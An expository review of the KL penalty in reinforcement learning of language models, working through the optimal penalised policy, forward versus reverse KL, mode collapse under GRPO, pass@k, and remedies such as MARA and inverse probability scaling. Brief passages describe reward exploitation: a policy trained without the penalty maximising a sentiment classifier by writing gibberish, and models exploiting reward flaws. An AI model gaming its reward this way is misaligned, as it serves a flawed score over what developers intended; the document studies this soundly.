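# Does a KL Penalty Preserve Old Behaviours or Limit New Ones? Exploration and Retention in KL-Regularised Policy Optimisation

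## The KL penalty and the two claims made for it

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring actions more likely. Developers apply it to large language models already trained on a huge body of text, for instance to make their answers more helpful or their mathematics more reliable. In many of these training runs, developers subtract a penalty from the score when the model moves away from a fixed copy of itself, usually the copy from which training started. This is called the KL penalty because it is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Defenders of the penalty say it preserves the original model's skills and the variety of its answers, while critics say it limits the model to what it already does.

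### Reinforcement learning on a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and the software randomly draws one according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. This makes the model a policy, written π, where π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x.

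Each round of training samples answers to a batch of prompts from the current policy, assigns each answer a numerical reward, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. The next round samples from the adjusted policy, so the policy produces its own training data. This creates a tension between exploration (trying answers that the policy rarely gives, or whose value is still uncertain) and exploitation (repeating the answers that have scored best so far). Training cannot directly reinforce an answer that is never sampled, because that answer never earns a reward.

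The reward can come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or it can be verifiable. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) describes a verifiable reward as the output of rule-based functions that compare an answer with a reference answer. Usually a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

### The objective, and the two directions of KL

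The fixed copy of the model is the reference policy, π_ref. With the penalty included, training tries to maximise

J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over the training prompts and over answers sampled from π. The penalty coefficient β sets how much reward one unit of divergence costs. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) states the same objective for correct-or-incorrect rewards and writes the divergence out as a sum over all possible answers:

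KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

For example, if a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, training might bring the policy to 50% each. The divergence, using natural logarithms, would then be 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats. If β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.05. If B is the correct answer, the average reward rises from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain about eight times the penalty.

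Computing that sum over all possible texts is infeasible, so implementations estimate it from answers the policy has just sampled. They run each answer through both models and subtract one log-probability from the other. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty for a single token as β times this difference.

Swapping the two distributions gives a different number. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the reverse KL, weights each answer by how often the trained policy gives it. KL(π_ref ‖ π), the forward KL, weights each answer by how often the reference gives it. For the two-answer prompt:

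| Trained policy (A / B) | Reverse KL, in nats | Forward KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% (same as reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 1% / 99% | 2.22 | 3.82 |

Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reverse KL is large when the new model puts a lot of probability where the reference puts little, and forward KL is large when the new model fails to cover what the reference found likely. The standard penalty uses reverse KL, which matters for the claim that it preserves old behaviour. If the policy stopped giving answer B entirely, reverse KL would rise only to 0.11 nats, while forward KL would go to infinity. Making B the standard answer would raise reverse KL about twenty times as much as losing it. So a behaviour that the reference showed only occasionally can disappear with only a small increase in the penalty.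 Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a fixed set of example answers, minimises the forward KL from those examples.

### Trust regions and entropy bonuses

KL divergence has other uses in reinforcement learning, and it is easy to confuse them when arguing about "the KL term". *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) sorts the earlier literature by what the policy is compared with.

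A limit on divergence from the policy's previous version is a trust region. It keeps a single update from going too far because of one noisy batch, but many small updates can still add up to a large move away from the starting point. Wang and Uchibe classify Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm for this kind of training, as a trust-region method.

When the reference distribution is uniform, giving every option the same probability, the KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus. Entropy, written H(π), measures how spread out the policy's choices are. It is zero when the policy always does the same thing and highest when all options are equally likely. With N options, KL(π ‖ uniform) equals log N − H(π), and log N is constant, so penalising the divergence is the same as rewarding entropy. This bonus weakens all the policy's tendencies, including the ones that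 make its sentences grammatical.

Only a penalty towards a fixed pretrained reference rewards resemblance to what the model had learned before. Expanding the logarithm shows how it does this:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + average of log π_ref(y | x) over answers sampled from π

The entropy term rewards variety, and the familiarity term rewards answers that are likely under the reference. In the two-answer example, entropy alone would favour giving each answer half the time, and familiarity alone would favour always giving A. Their sum is highest at 90/10, which is the reference itself. One can argue from the entropy term that the penalty keeps the policy trying different things, or from the familiarity term that it holds the policy to old behaviour.

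Developers can also change the balance between variety and familiarity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a KL penalty towards the initial model and a separate entropy bonus, each with its own coefficient. By the identity above, the bonus increases the weight on variety without changing the weight on familiarity.

### What the early papers wanted the penalty for

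The KL penalty came to language models from control theory. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work on KL-control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which studied a class of control problems with convenient solutions.

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, used the KL penalty for "conservative fine-tuning". They trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then improved it by reinforcement learning with rewards for obeying rules of music theory. They knew the rules didn't fully describe good music, so they wanted the network to keep what it had learned from real songs. They also welcomed the entropy term as a by-product that would keep the samples diverse. The network did keep what it had learned, at least about the melodies themselves. When trained on the rules alone, it chose notes that were close to random by the original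 network's probabilities. The versions that took account of the original network stayed more plausible by that standard, and excessively repeated notes fell from 63% to almost none. But retention was measured by the average log-probability under the original network, which is the same as the familiarity term and does not measure whether other skills survived.

The same paper contains an early sign that the penalty may also limit new behaviours. In a second experiment, the network wrote chemical formulas for drug-like molecules. Training raised the share of valid formulas from 30.3% to 35.8%, but the molecules tended to be simpler and richer in carbon, and a standard score of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Jaques and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward, which simple molecules satisfy easily, and partly to the original network, which already assigned carbon a high probability.

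Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used the penalty for a different purpose in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They wanted to improve a chat system using a fixed set of past conversations, without letting it try anything new on people during training. A learning algorithm trained this way tends to overrate replies about which it has little data, and it cannot correct the mistake by trying them. The penalty made up for this lack of exploration by keeping the policy near replies that were realistic and likely to appear in the data. Its entropy term also countered the tendency of dialogue systems to collapse into a few dull replies.

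Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty when training a pretrained language model on human judgments. People picked the best of four continuations of a text, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and PPO trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to score well with the reward model. The paper gives three purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and in the style tasks it is part of the task itself, because the human judges looked at style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

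Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy without the penalty, using an automatic classifier of positive sentiment as the reward. The policy reached a score equivalent to 99.97% positive but wrote gibberish, strings of words such as "easily" and "instantly". With an entropy bonus in place of the penalty, the output was more varied but still gibberish. This is fairly strong evidence that the familiarity term was what prevented gibberish in this case. The melody experiment also suggests that the familiarity term matters more than the entropy term. One version rewarded familiarity without an entropy term, and listeners rated its melodies no differently from those of the best version that had both. However, the software still drew notes at random in proportion to their estimated value, which restores some variety.

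Ziegler and colleagues trained with the penalty and found that the further they let the policy move from the original model, the more reward it earned and the less natural its text became. Both sides of the later argument can cite this trade-off.

### GRPO, entropy collapse and pass@k

Much of the current argument concerns models trained to reason, many of them with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO needs an additional network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 16 of 64 answers are correct, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and the update raises or lowers the probability of every token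 in the answer accordingly. If all the answers score the same, the group's rewards have no effect on the update.

The GRPO objective discourages large policy changes in two ways. Clipping compares the policy with the slightly older version that produced the samples and, like a trust region, removes the incentive to move far from it in one update. The KL penalty lowers the objective as the policy diverges from the reference policy. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.04 and used a learned reward model. Later work often pairs GRPO with a verifier that marks each answer right or wrong, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) does.

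Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in the policy's entropy early in training. The samples for a question become nearly alike, so later rounds have few alternatives to reinforce. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe a related problem that they call distribution collapse. If the objective is reward alone and a single answer has the highest reward, the best policy gives that answer every time. This would hold even if exploration were perfect and the reward exactly right, so distribution collapse is a property of the objective, whereas entropy collapse arises during training.

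Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and pass@1 is single-attempt accuracy. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, if a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, its pass@1 is 30%, and with twenty attempts at each it will almost certainly solve both. If training then makes the model always solve the first and never the second, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@20 falls to 50%. Researchers therefore use pass@k at large k as a rough measure of how many problems a model can still solve, rather than how reliably it solves them.

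### The two claims

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* makes the preserving claim most plainly. The penalty anchors the policy to the base model when β is above zero, but at zero the objective makes no reference to that model, "opening the door to catastrophic forgetting". Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty explains why a fine-tuned model keeps the fluency and diversity of the original. Lambert presents it as the most common remedy for a model that learns too much from one reward and gets worse at everything else. The preserving side also makes a claim about exploration. Jaques and colleagues remarked in *Sequence Tutor* that KL-control produces policies with some built-in randomness, which can serve as a way of exploring. However, the melody results they chose to present came from a cruder method that occasionally picks a note at random.

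The limiting claim starts from a point that Korbak and colleagues concede, that staying close to the original model almost always costs some reward. The developers of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model trained with GRPO, periodically replaced the reference with the latest policy, and explained this as a balance between how far the policy can explore and how stable the training is. That would make little sense if a fixed reference did not hold exploration back, though their explanation is a design rationale and not a measurement. (Some recipes drop the penalty for more mundane reasons: *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) does so for simplicity and to save memory.)

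*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that a KL penalty can cancel the exploration bonus used by one family of methods. These methods add the bonus when training the reward model, to make it optimistic so that the policy will try answers whose value is unknown. Under a KL penalty, the best policy is the reference with its probabilities reweighted according to reward, so any reward can be rewritten in terms of the ratio between the trained policy and the reference. When the bonus is rewritten this way, it is zero for every policy, and training ends with the same set of policies as it would have without the bonus. The proof covers only this family of methods and does not show that the penalty prevents exploration in general.

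The two claims are often about different things. Korbak and colleagues consider the best policy the objective allows, whether or not training reaches it, while the DeepSeek developers were concerned with the outputs the policy explores during training. Forgetting also occurs on tasks missing from the training prompts, and the objective contains no KL term for those tasks.

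## What the penalised objective asks for

The best policy under the penalised objective has an exact formula. For any reward and any β, the formula gives the odds between an old behaviour and a new one, so we can address this part of the dispute by calculation.

### The best policy

Take a single prompt and write R(y) for the reward that answer y earns. Reverse KL is an average over the policy's own answers, so the whole objective is one average:

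J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ R(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Taking out a factor of −β and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) ) ]

The terms π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

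J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*. We get π* by multiplying the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

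Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior (the belief before the evidence), exp(R(y)/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior (the belief afterwards). The smaller β is, the more strongly the reward counts. A reward of 1 favours an answer over one with no reward by 2.7 to 1 at β = 1, and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1.

This reading separates the problem of defining a good target from the problem of reaching it in training. Korbak and colleagues also use it to argue that the recipe works because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward alone makes the text degenerate, while Generative Distributional Control, which matches a target distribution but is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, gets comparable results. They admit that the Bayesian view gives little help in choosing β. It also does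 not explain why, in one set of experiments, reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

### When a new behaviour overtakes an old one

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels Z. For a new behaviour and an old one, this leaves

ln[ π*(new) / π*(old) ] = ln[ π_ref(new) / π_ref(old) ] + [ R(new) − R(old) ] / β

The new behaviour is therefore the more probable of the two only if

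R(new) − R(old) > β · ln[ π_ref(old) / π_ref(new) ]

The right-hand side is the extra reward a rarer behaviour needs to overtake the old one. Because of the logarithm, it rises slowly, by about 2.3β for each tenfold increase in rarity. A behaviour a million times rarer than the old one needs 13.8β of extra reward, which is 0.55 at β = 0.04 and 0.014 at β = 0.001. But if the two behaviours have equal reward, the left-hand side is zero, and the rarer one can't overtake at any β above zero.

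Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem wrongly 90% of the time. It solves it by a familiar method 9.9% of the time and by a new method 0.1% of the time. Either correct method earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The best policy is then:

| | Wrong answers | Familiar correct method | New correct method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Best policy at β = 1 | 0.768 | 0.230 | 0.002 |
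| Best policy at β = 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.990 | 0.010 |

The familiar method stays 99 times as probable as the new one in every row. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference with its wrong answers removed and the correct ones in their old proportions. The new method becomes ten times as common, but only because probability moves from wrong answers to correct ones. Its probability can grow by at most a factor of 1 divided by the reference's success rate. If the reference solved the problem half the time, the new method's probability could at most double.

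This changes if the new method earns a higher reward, perhaps because it is shorter and the developer rewards brevity. With a reward of 1.2, it becomes as common as the familiar method when β = 0.2 / ln 99, or about 0.044. At β = 0.1, only about 7% of the correct answers use the new method, and at β = 0.02 more than 99% do. Each method accounts for at least a tenth of the correct answers only when β is between about 0.03 and 0.08. Lowering β therefore moves the policy from the familiar method to the higher-reward one, with a fairly short interval where both are common, rather than steadily narrowing or widening the range of methods.

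*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested this condition by training a simple policy with 100 options. One group of options had a reward of 0.75 and another had a reward of 1.0, but the lower-reward group was more probable under the reference policy. According to the formula, the preference should switch between the groups at a β of about 0.132. The trained policies preferred the lower-reward group at 0.15 and the higher-reward group at 0.10, as predicted.

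### Why the target is often concentrated

In this literature, a mode is a cluster of similar good answers, and mode collapse is the loss of most of these clusters. GX-Chen and colleagues asked whether a model that solved the penalised objective perfectly would still give varied answers. They found that it often wouldn't with the settings developers commonly use.

When rewards differ, a low β concentrates the policy on the answers with the highest reward. If two answers are equally probable under the reference and one earns 0.1 more, then at β = 0.001 the best policy makes it about 10^43 times as probable as the other. A learned reward model is unlikely to be accurate enough to justify such a large ratio, so small errors in its scores can determine which answer the policy keeps. When rewards are equal, as they usually are for correct answers under a verifiable reward, the best policy keeps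 the reference's odds between the answers at any positive β.

The question in the paper's title fits unequal rewards better than equal ones. When rewards are equal, the best policy keeps whatever imbalance the reference had without adding to it. If the reference used two correct methods equally often, the best policy would too. If one method is much more dominant after training than it was in the reference, training has not reached the best policy, and the formula for that policy can't explain why.

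In the paper's simplest experiment with a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded either number equally as long as the format was correct. Under the ordinary KL penalty, across a range of β values, all but one of the runs settled on a single number, mostly 1, which the original model already favoured. The formula for the best policy never makes 2 more probable than 1 here, so any run that settled on 2 can't have been converging to that policy. Something in the learning process must have contributed to the collapse.

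Juneja and colleagues answer the charge of collapse with a proof that the penalty prevents it. If the reference gives every option some probability, so does the best policy, because multiplying a positive number by an exponential can't produce zero. They conclude that the policy cannot collapse onto one option or a few. The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends on what counts as collapse, because the proof doesn't put a useful lower limit on any probability. In the worked example at β = 0.01, the best policy still gives wrong answers a probability of about 3 in 10^43, so no developer would ever see one. A useful behaviour would become just as rare if its reward were only slightly below a rival's and β were small enough.

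The proof also depends on the reference giving every option some probability. If the reference gives an option zero probability and the policy gives it any, reverse KL becomes infinite, and no finite reward can offset that. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes a milder version of the problem in policies that choose from a continuous range of actions. As the reference concentrates its probability on one action, the divergence from it grows without limit, and the paper finds that this makes learning slow and unstable. Language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, so a new behaviour is usually heavily penalised but not ruled out.

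### Whether forward KL repairs this

Forward KL penalises the policy for dropping behaviours that were likely under the reference, so it seems an obvious way to keep rare behaviours. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in reasoning models to reverse KL, which it describes as "mode-seeking". To address this, it uses groups of sampled answers to approximate the forward KL from a target distribution to the policy.

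GX-Chen and colleagues think the usual intuition about the two directions of KL is misleading here, because it comes from fitting a simple shape, such as a single bell curve, to data with several peaks. In that case, reverse KL settles on one peak, while forward KL spreads the curve across all of them. A model flexible enough to match the data exactly will do so with either direction. If the target puts 99% of its probability on one method, changing the direction doesn't make the target more varied. A large language model is flexible, but it may not be flexible enough, or train for long enough, to match its target exactly. The direction could still affect which behaviours it loses during training.

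Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one does change the target. The best policy becomes

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( Λ − R(y) )

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so their odds are again the reference's odds. In the worked example at β = 0.1, about 91% of answers are correct, still split 99 to 1 between the two methods. The other 9% are wrong, compared with 0.04% under reverse KL.

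With unequal rewards, forward KL makes more of a difference. If the new method earns 1.2, it becomes as likely as the familiar one at a β of about 0.58, compared with 0.044 under reverse KL. At a β of 0.58, however, 43% of the answers are still wrong. As β falls further, the policy still concentrates on the new method, but considerably more slowly than under reverse KL. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, under forward KL, everything except the best-rewarded strategy gets at most β(1 − p)/Δ of the probability, where p is the best strategy's probability under the reference and Δ is its lead in reward over the next best. With a lead of 0.2 and β = 0.01, everything else gets at most 5%, whereas under reverse KL the familiar method would keep about one part in five million.

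The forward case also matters because of how GRPO computes its penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) explains that GRPO's estimate has the correct average value for reverse KL but pushes the model's weights in the direction that forward KL would. GRPO also penalises each token only for the divergence at that token, whereas a penalty on the whole answer also counts the divergence of the tokens that follow. The formula for π* is exact for the whole-answer penalty but only a guide to GRPO's target. The token-by-token penalty isn't necessarily a defect, since Zhang and Ba find that it suits long chains of reasoning better.

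### Paying for unfamiliar answers

An entropy bonus can shift the odds between equally rewarded answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding one with coefficient η raises the reference probabilities to the power β/(β + η), which flattens them. With η equal to β, the 99-to-1 ratio becomes about 10 to 1. But the bonus flattens the probabilities of all possible texts, including ungrammatical ones.

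Their own method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), makes the correction only for good answers. The developer sets a reward threshold for what counts as good. In each batch of samples, the software finds the good answer that is most probable under the reference and uses it as the anchor, z. Each good answer y then receives a new reward:

R(z) + β · [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ]

This is the reward that makes y as probable as z under the best policy. Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. In the worked example at β = 0.1, the new method would earn 1 + 0.1 × ln 99, or about 1.46. The two correct methods would then have almost 50% each, and wrong answers would have about 0.02%. MARA bases each answer's bonus on its rarity under the reference, so it doesn't need to measure how different two answers are. It can add the bonus only to answers the policy has sampled.

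The same formula has a drawback. Among good answers, MARA removes the reference's advantage for natural over unnatural text. If a verifier checks only the final result, a garbled solution that ends correctly counts as good, and the new target makes it as probable as a clear one. Preventing garbled text was one of the main reasons for the penalty, so MARA depends heavily on how well the reward measures quality.

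On the task of picking 1 or 2, many of the MARA runs learned to give the two numbers almost equally often, with no loss of correct formatting. The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer open-ended questions and tested it with a reward model it hadn't trained on:

| Training method | Score from the separate reward model | Estimated distinct ideas in ten answers |
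|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, a similar algorithm | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The counts of distinct ideas have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward version's count clearly differs from the others. On another measure, which scores how far apart the answers are in meaning, neither version of MARA did better than GRPO, and all the trained models scored below the original model.

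The results for drug design were also modest. The task was to propose molecules that bind to a protein and that chemists could make. In 10,000 attempts, a model trained with MARA found 6,834 high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard algorithm. MARA's molecules were no more varied in structure. On a harder task, which allowed only one common type of chemical reaction, MARA did better in some settings, but in one setting the standard algorithm found more molecules (1,488 to 1,404). The experiments support the idea that changing the target can preserve variety, most clearly when there are only a few possible answers. They don't show that a concentrated target is the main reason large models lose variety in practice.

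### What happens with no penalty

The penalty holds the new method at 1 in 100. If it is removed by setting β to zero, the objective is only the average reward, and every mixture of the two correct methods earns the maximum. The split between them then depends on the learning process.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this process favours whatever is already common. They study a policy that chooses from a fixed list of outcomes, each with its own adjustable score, and that follows the exact gradient of the average reward. There is no sampling noise, and no outcome goes unexplored. If p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage (its reward minus the current average), then

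rate of change of log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

A common outcome appears in more of the samples, so it gets more of the reinforcement. In the worked example, the average reward starts at 0.1 and both correct methods have an advantage of 0.9. The familiar method's score rises at a rate of 0.099 × 0.9 = 0.089, and the new method's at 0.0009. If we treat each row of answers as a single outcome and follow these equations until 99% of answers are correct, the odds of the familiar method over the new one grow from 99 to 1 to about 2,900 to 1. The new method's probability falls from 0.1% to about 0.03%, while the best policy at β = 0.1 would have given it 1%, about thirty times as much.

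So in this setting the penalty protects the rare method but never lets it catch up. Sinha and colleagues write that the penalty "merely opposes this pressure" and needs careful tuning. Its effect can be very weak. When the odds against the rare method reach 2,900 to 1, the penalty favours that method by β × ln(2,900/99), or about 3.4β. At β = 0.001, that is equivalent to 0.003 of extra reward, compared with 1 for a correct answer.

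The paper's theorem doesn't support its strongest claim, that collapse is inevitable whatever regularisation a developer adds. The theorem covers only the maximisation of average reward. A KL penalty changes that objective, and the best policy under the new one keeps the reference policy's odds between equally rewarded answers. Even without a penalty, the drift slows as nearly all the answers become correct, because their advantages shrink towards zero, and it would stop if every outcome earned the same reward.

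The experiments do suggest that the drift can overcome a weak opposing force. In a small grid world, two destinations gave the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. A policy trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus reached both destinations early in training, but ended up going almost only to the one with more paths. If it had used every path equally often, it would have split its visits five to one.

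Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. This cancels the extra reinforcement that common outcomes receive, and in their simplified setting the policy settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards. Two correct methods with equal rewards would each end up with half the probability. In practice, the software estimates an outcome's probability from how often it appears in the group of samples. If 15 of 16 answers use the familiar method and one uses the new one, a reward of 1 becomes about 1.07 for each familiar answer and 16 for the new one, although a cap usually limits the larger reward.

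They tested the correction with a four-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3, on puzzles with several valid solutions. All the runs kept a KL penalty towards the original model. The share of valid solutions found rose from 16% to 44% on puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions. These gains are much larger than MARA's, though on different tasks. The gains also depended on the settings. With groups of 4 samples instead of 16, the model found only 18% of the solutions to the cause-and-effect puzzles.

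Inverse probability scaling works only if the software can distinguish the outcomes. In a mathematics problem with one correct number, a verifier that checks only the final answer would count the familiar and new methods as the same outcome, so the scaling would not correct the balance between them. MARA avoids this problem by comparing whole texts, but for the same reason it can reward a garbled text.

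### One property behind both claims

The best policy under the penalty keeps the relative odds of equally rewarded answers the same as in the reference. This protects a rare method from the drift that average reward alone can produce, but it also prevents a new, rarer method from becoming more common than an old one that earns the same reward. Lowering β helps a new method that earns more than the old one, and it makes all correct answers more likely relative to wrong ones, but it does not change the odds between two methods that earn the same.

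To change those odds, a developer has to change the reward or the reference. *SAGE*, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reshapes the reference to encourage the less common lines of reasoning where several look plausible. It keeps the penalty, on the grounds that removing it can let a model exploit flaws in the reward.

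## How the penalty acts on what the model tries

The formula for the best policy gives only the end point of ideal training. During training, the penalty acts on each update to the policy but has no direct effect on which answers are sampled. Critics sometimes blame it for limits that come from sampling alone.

### One training step

In each training step, after scoring the sampled answers, the software charges every token a penalty of

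β · [ log π(token) − log π_ref(token) ]

where both probabilities depend on the text so far. It is positive if training has made the token more likely than it was under the reference. If training has made the token less likely, the penalty is negative and works as a small reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out a mismatch in timing: the reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty falls on every token along the way.

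Suppose a token that opens a useful line of reasoning has a probability of 0.01 under the reference, and training raises it to 0.5. Each time the policy uses the token, the penalty is β · ln(0.5/0.01) = β · ln 50, or about 3.9β. At β = 0.04 this is 0.16, compared with a reward of 1 that may come thousands of tokens later. For an answer that needs ten such tokens, the penalty would total 1.56, more than the reward. At β = 0.001, it would total only 0.04.

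At the first step the policy and the reference are identical, so the penalty is zero for every token, however rare. Choosing a rare token costs nothing; making it more common does. The penalty therefore doesn't prevent a lucky first attempt, but it weakens the reinforcement that follows, and more so as the token becomes more common. It also keeps acting when the reward gives no direction. If every answer in a GRPO group earns the same reward, the penalty is the only part of the objective that still moves the policy, and it moves the token back towards 0.01. (The figures above apply to algorithms that subtract the penalty from the reward. GRPO estimates it differently, so the amounts differ, but its penalty also starts at zero and grows as the policy moves away.)

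### What the samples leave out

If a behaviour has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance that a group of 16 samples contains it at least once is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. This calculation does not include β, so removing the penalty does not change the starting chance. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) notes that for rare behaviours the chance is roughly the group size times the behaviour's probability. Doubling the chance therefore requires about twice as many samples.

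GRPO also needs both right and wrong answers in the group. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that a policy that solves a problem 20% of the time produces a mixed group of eight about 83% of the time. At a 10% success rate, this falls to about 57%.

A mixed group can still miss the behaviour that matters. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the policy without containing a particular rare kind of correct answer. If μ is the probability of any correct answer, τ the probability of the rare kind, and N the group size, the chance is

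(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

In the earlier example, the reference solved a problem by a familiar method 9.9% of the time and by a new method 0.1% of the time. The formula then gives:

| Group size | Group contains the new method | Group changes the policy without containing it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 80% |
| 64 | 6% | 94% |
| 1,024 | 64% | 36% |

When the group contains only the familiar method, the update makes that method more likely. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the new method can become less likely even while the policy's overall success rate rises. This risk is greatest for medium-sized groups, because very small groups often leave the policy unchanged and very large ones usually include the new method.

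Plyusov and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B without a KL penalty. Average pass@256 on mathematics tests was 75.0% with groups of 2, 64.1% with groups of 8 and 70.1% with groups of 32. However, the formula doesn't predict where the low point will fall in a real model. The model trained with groups of 2 also had the lowest pass@1.

A KL penalty can slow the policy's drift towards the familiar method, though it can't put the new method into a sample. With groups of 8, adding the penalty raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 72.0% and left pass@1 almost unchanged. Lowering the learning rate instead raised pass@256 to 69.2%, so much of the penalty's benefit may come from changing the model less.

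### Critical tokens in an addition task

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied how the penalty acts on individual tokens, using a task small enough to inspect step by step. They trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch to add numbers of up to 7 digits. The model wrote out its working by copying the digits of both numbers into lists, adding the last pair, noting the carry, and copying the shortened lists onto the next line. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 8-digit numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm, A2C (advantage actor-critic), compares the reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

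The model's mistakes on longer numbers came mostly from a few tokens where it had to depart from its earlier training. After copying the seventh digit, for instance, it had to write a comma and continue to the eighth, but in its training examples the list had always ended by then. Vassoyan and colleagues call these "critical tokens", which they define as tokens where an error almost always makes the final answer wrong and where the pretrained model is much less certain than elsewhere.

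Under the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often rose and then fell back to about its starting level. The paper attributes this, cautiously, to the pull of the penalty. Its remedy is to weight the penalty at each token by how certain the reference is:

penalty = α · J^k · log( π / π_ref ), with J = (H_max − H) / H_max

Here α is the penalty coefficient, H is the entropy of the reference's next-token probabilities, and H_max is the highest entropy possible. J is 1 when the reference gives one token all the probability and 0 when it gives every token the same probability. In the main comparison, α was 5 and the exponent k was 150.

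The exponent is so large because the pretrained model was almost certain about nearly every token. Its certainty averaged 0.13 lower at critical tokens than at others. If its certainty at other tokens was close to 1, a typical critical token had a J of about 0.87, and 0.87^150 is roughly one in a billion. The weighting therefore removes almost all of the penalty at critical tokens, while a token with a J of 0.999 keeps 86% of it.

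The model trained with the weighted penalty did clearly better in the main comparison, and the right choices at critical tokens became likely and stayed likely. The difference was most visible at two of the six critical tokens tracked, because the model already got the other four right nearly every time. In a further test, averaged over nine random seeds, exponents from 10 to 500 beat the standard penalty only slightly, with wide error margins.

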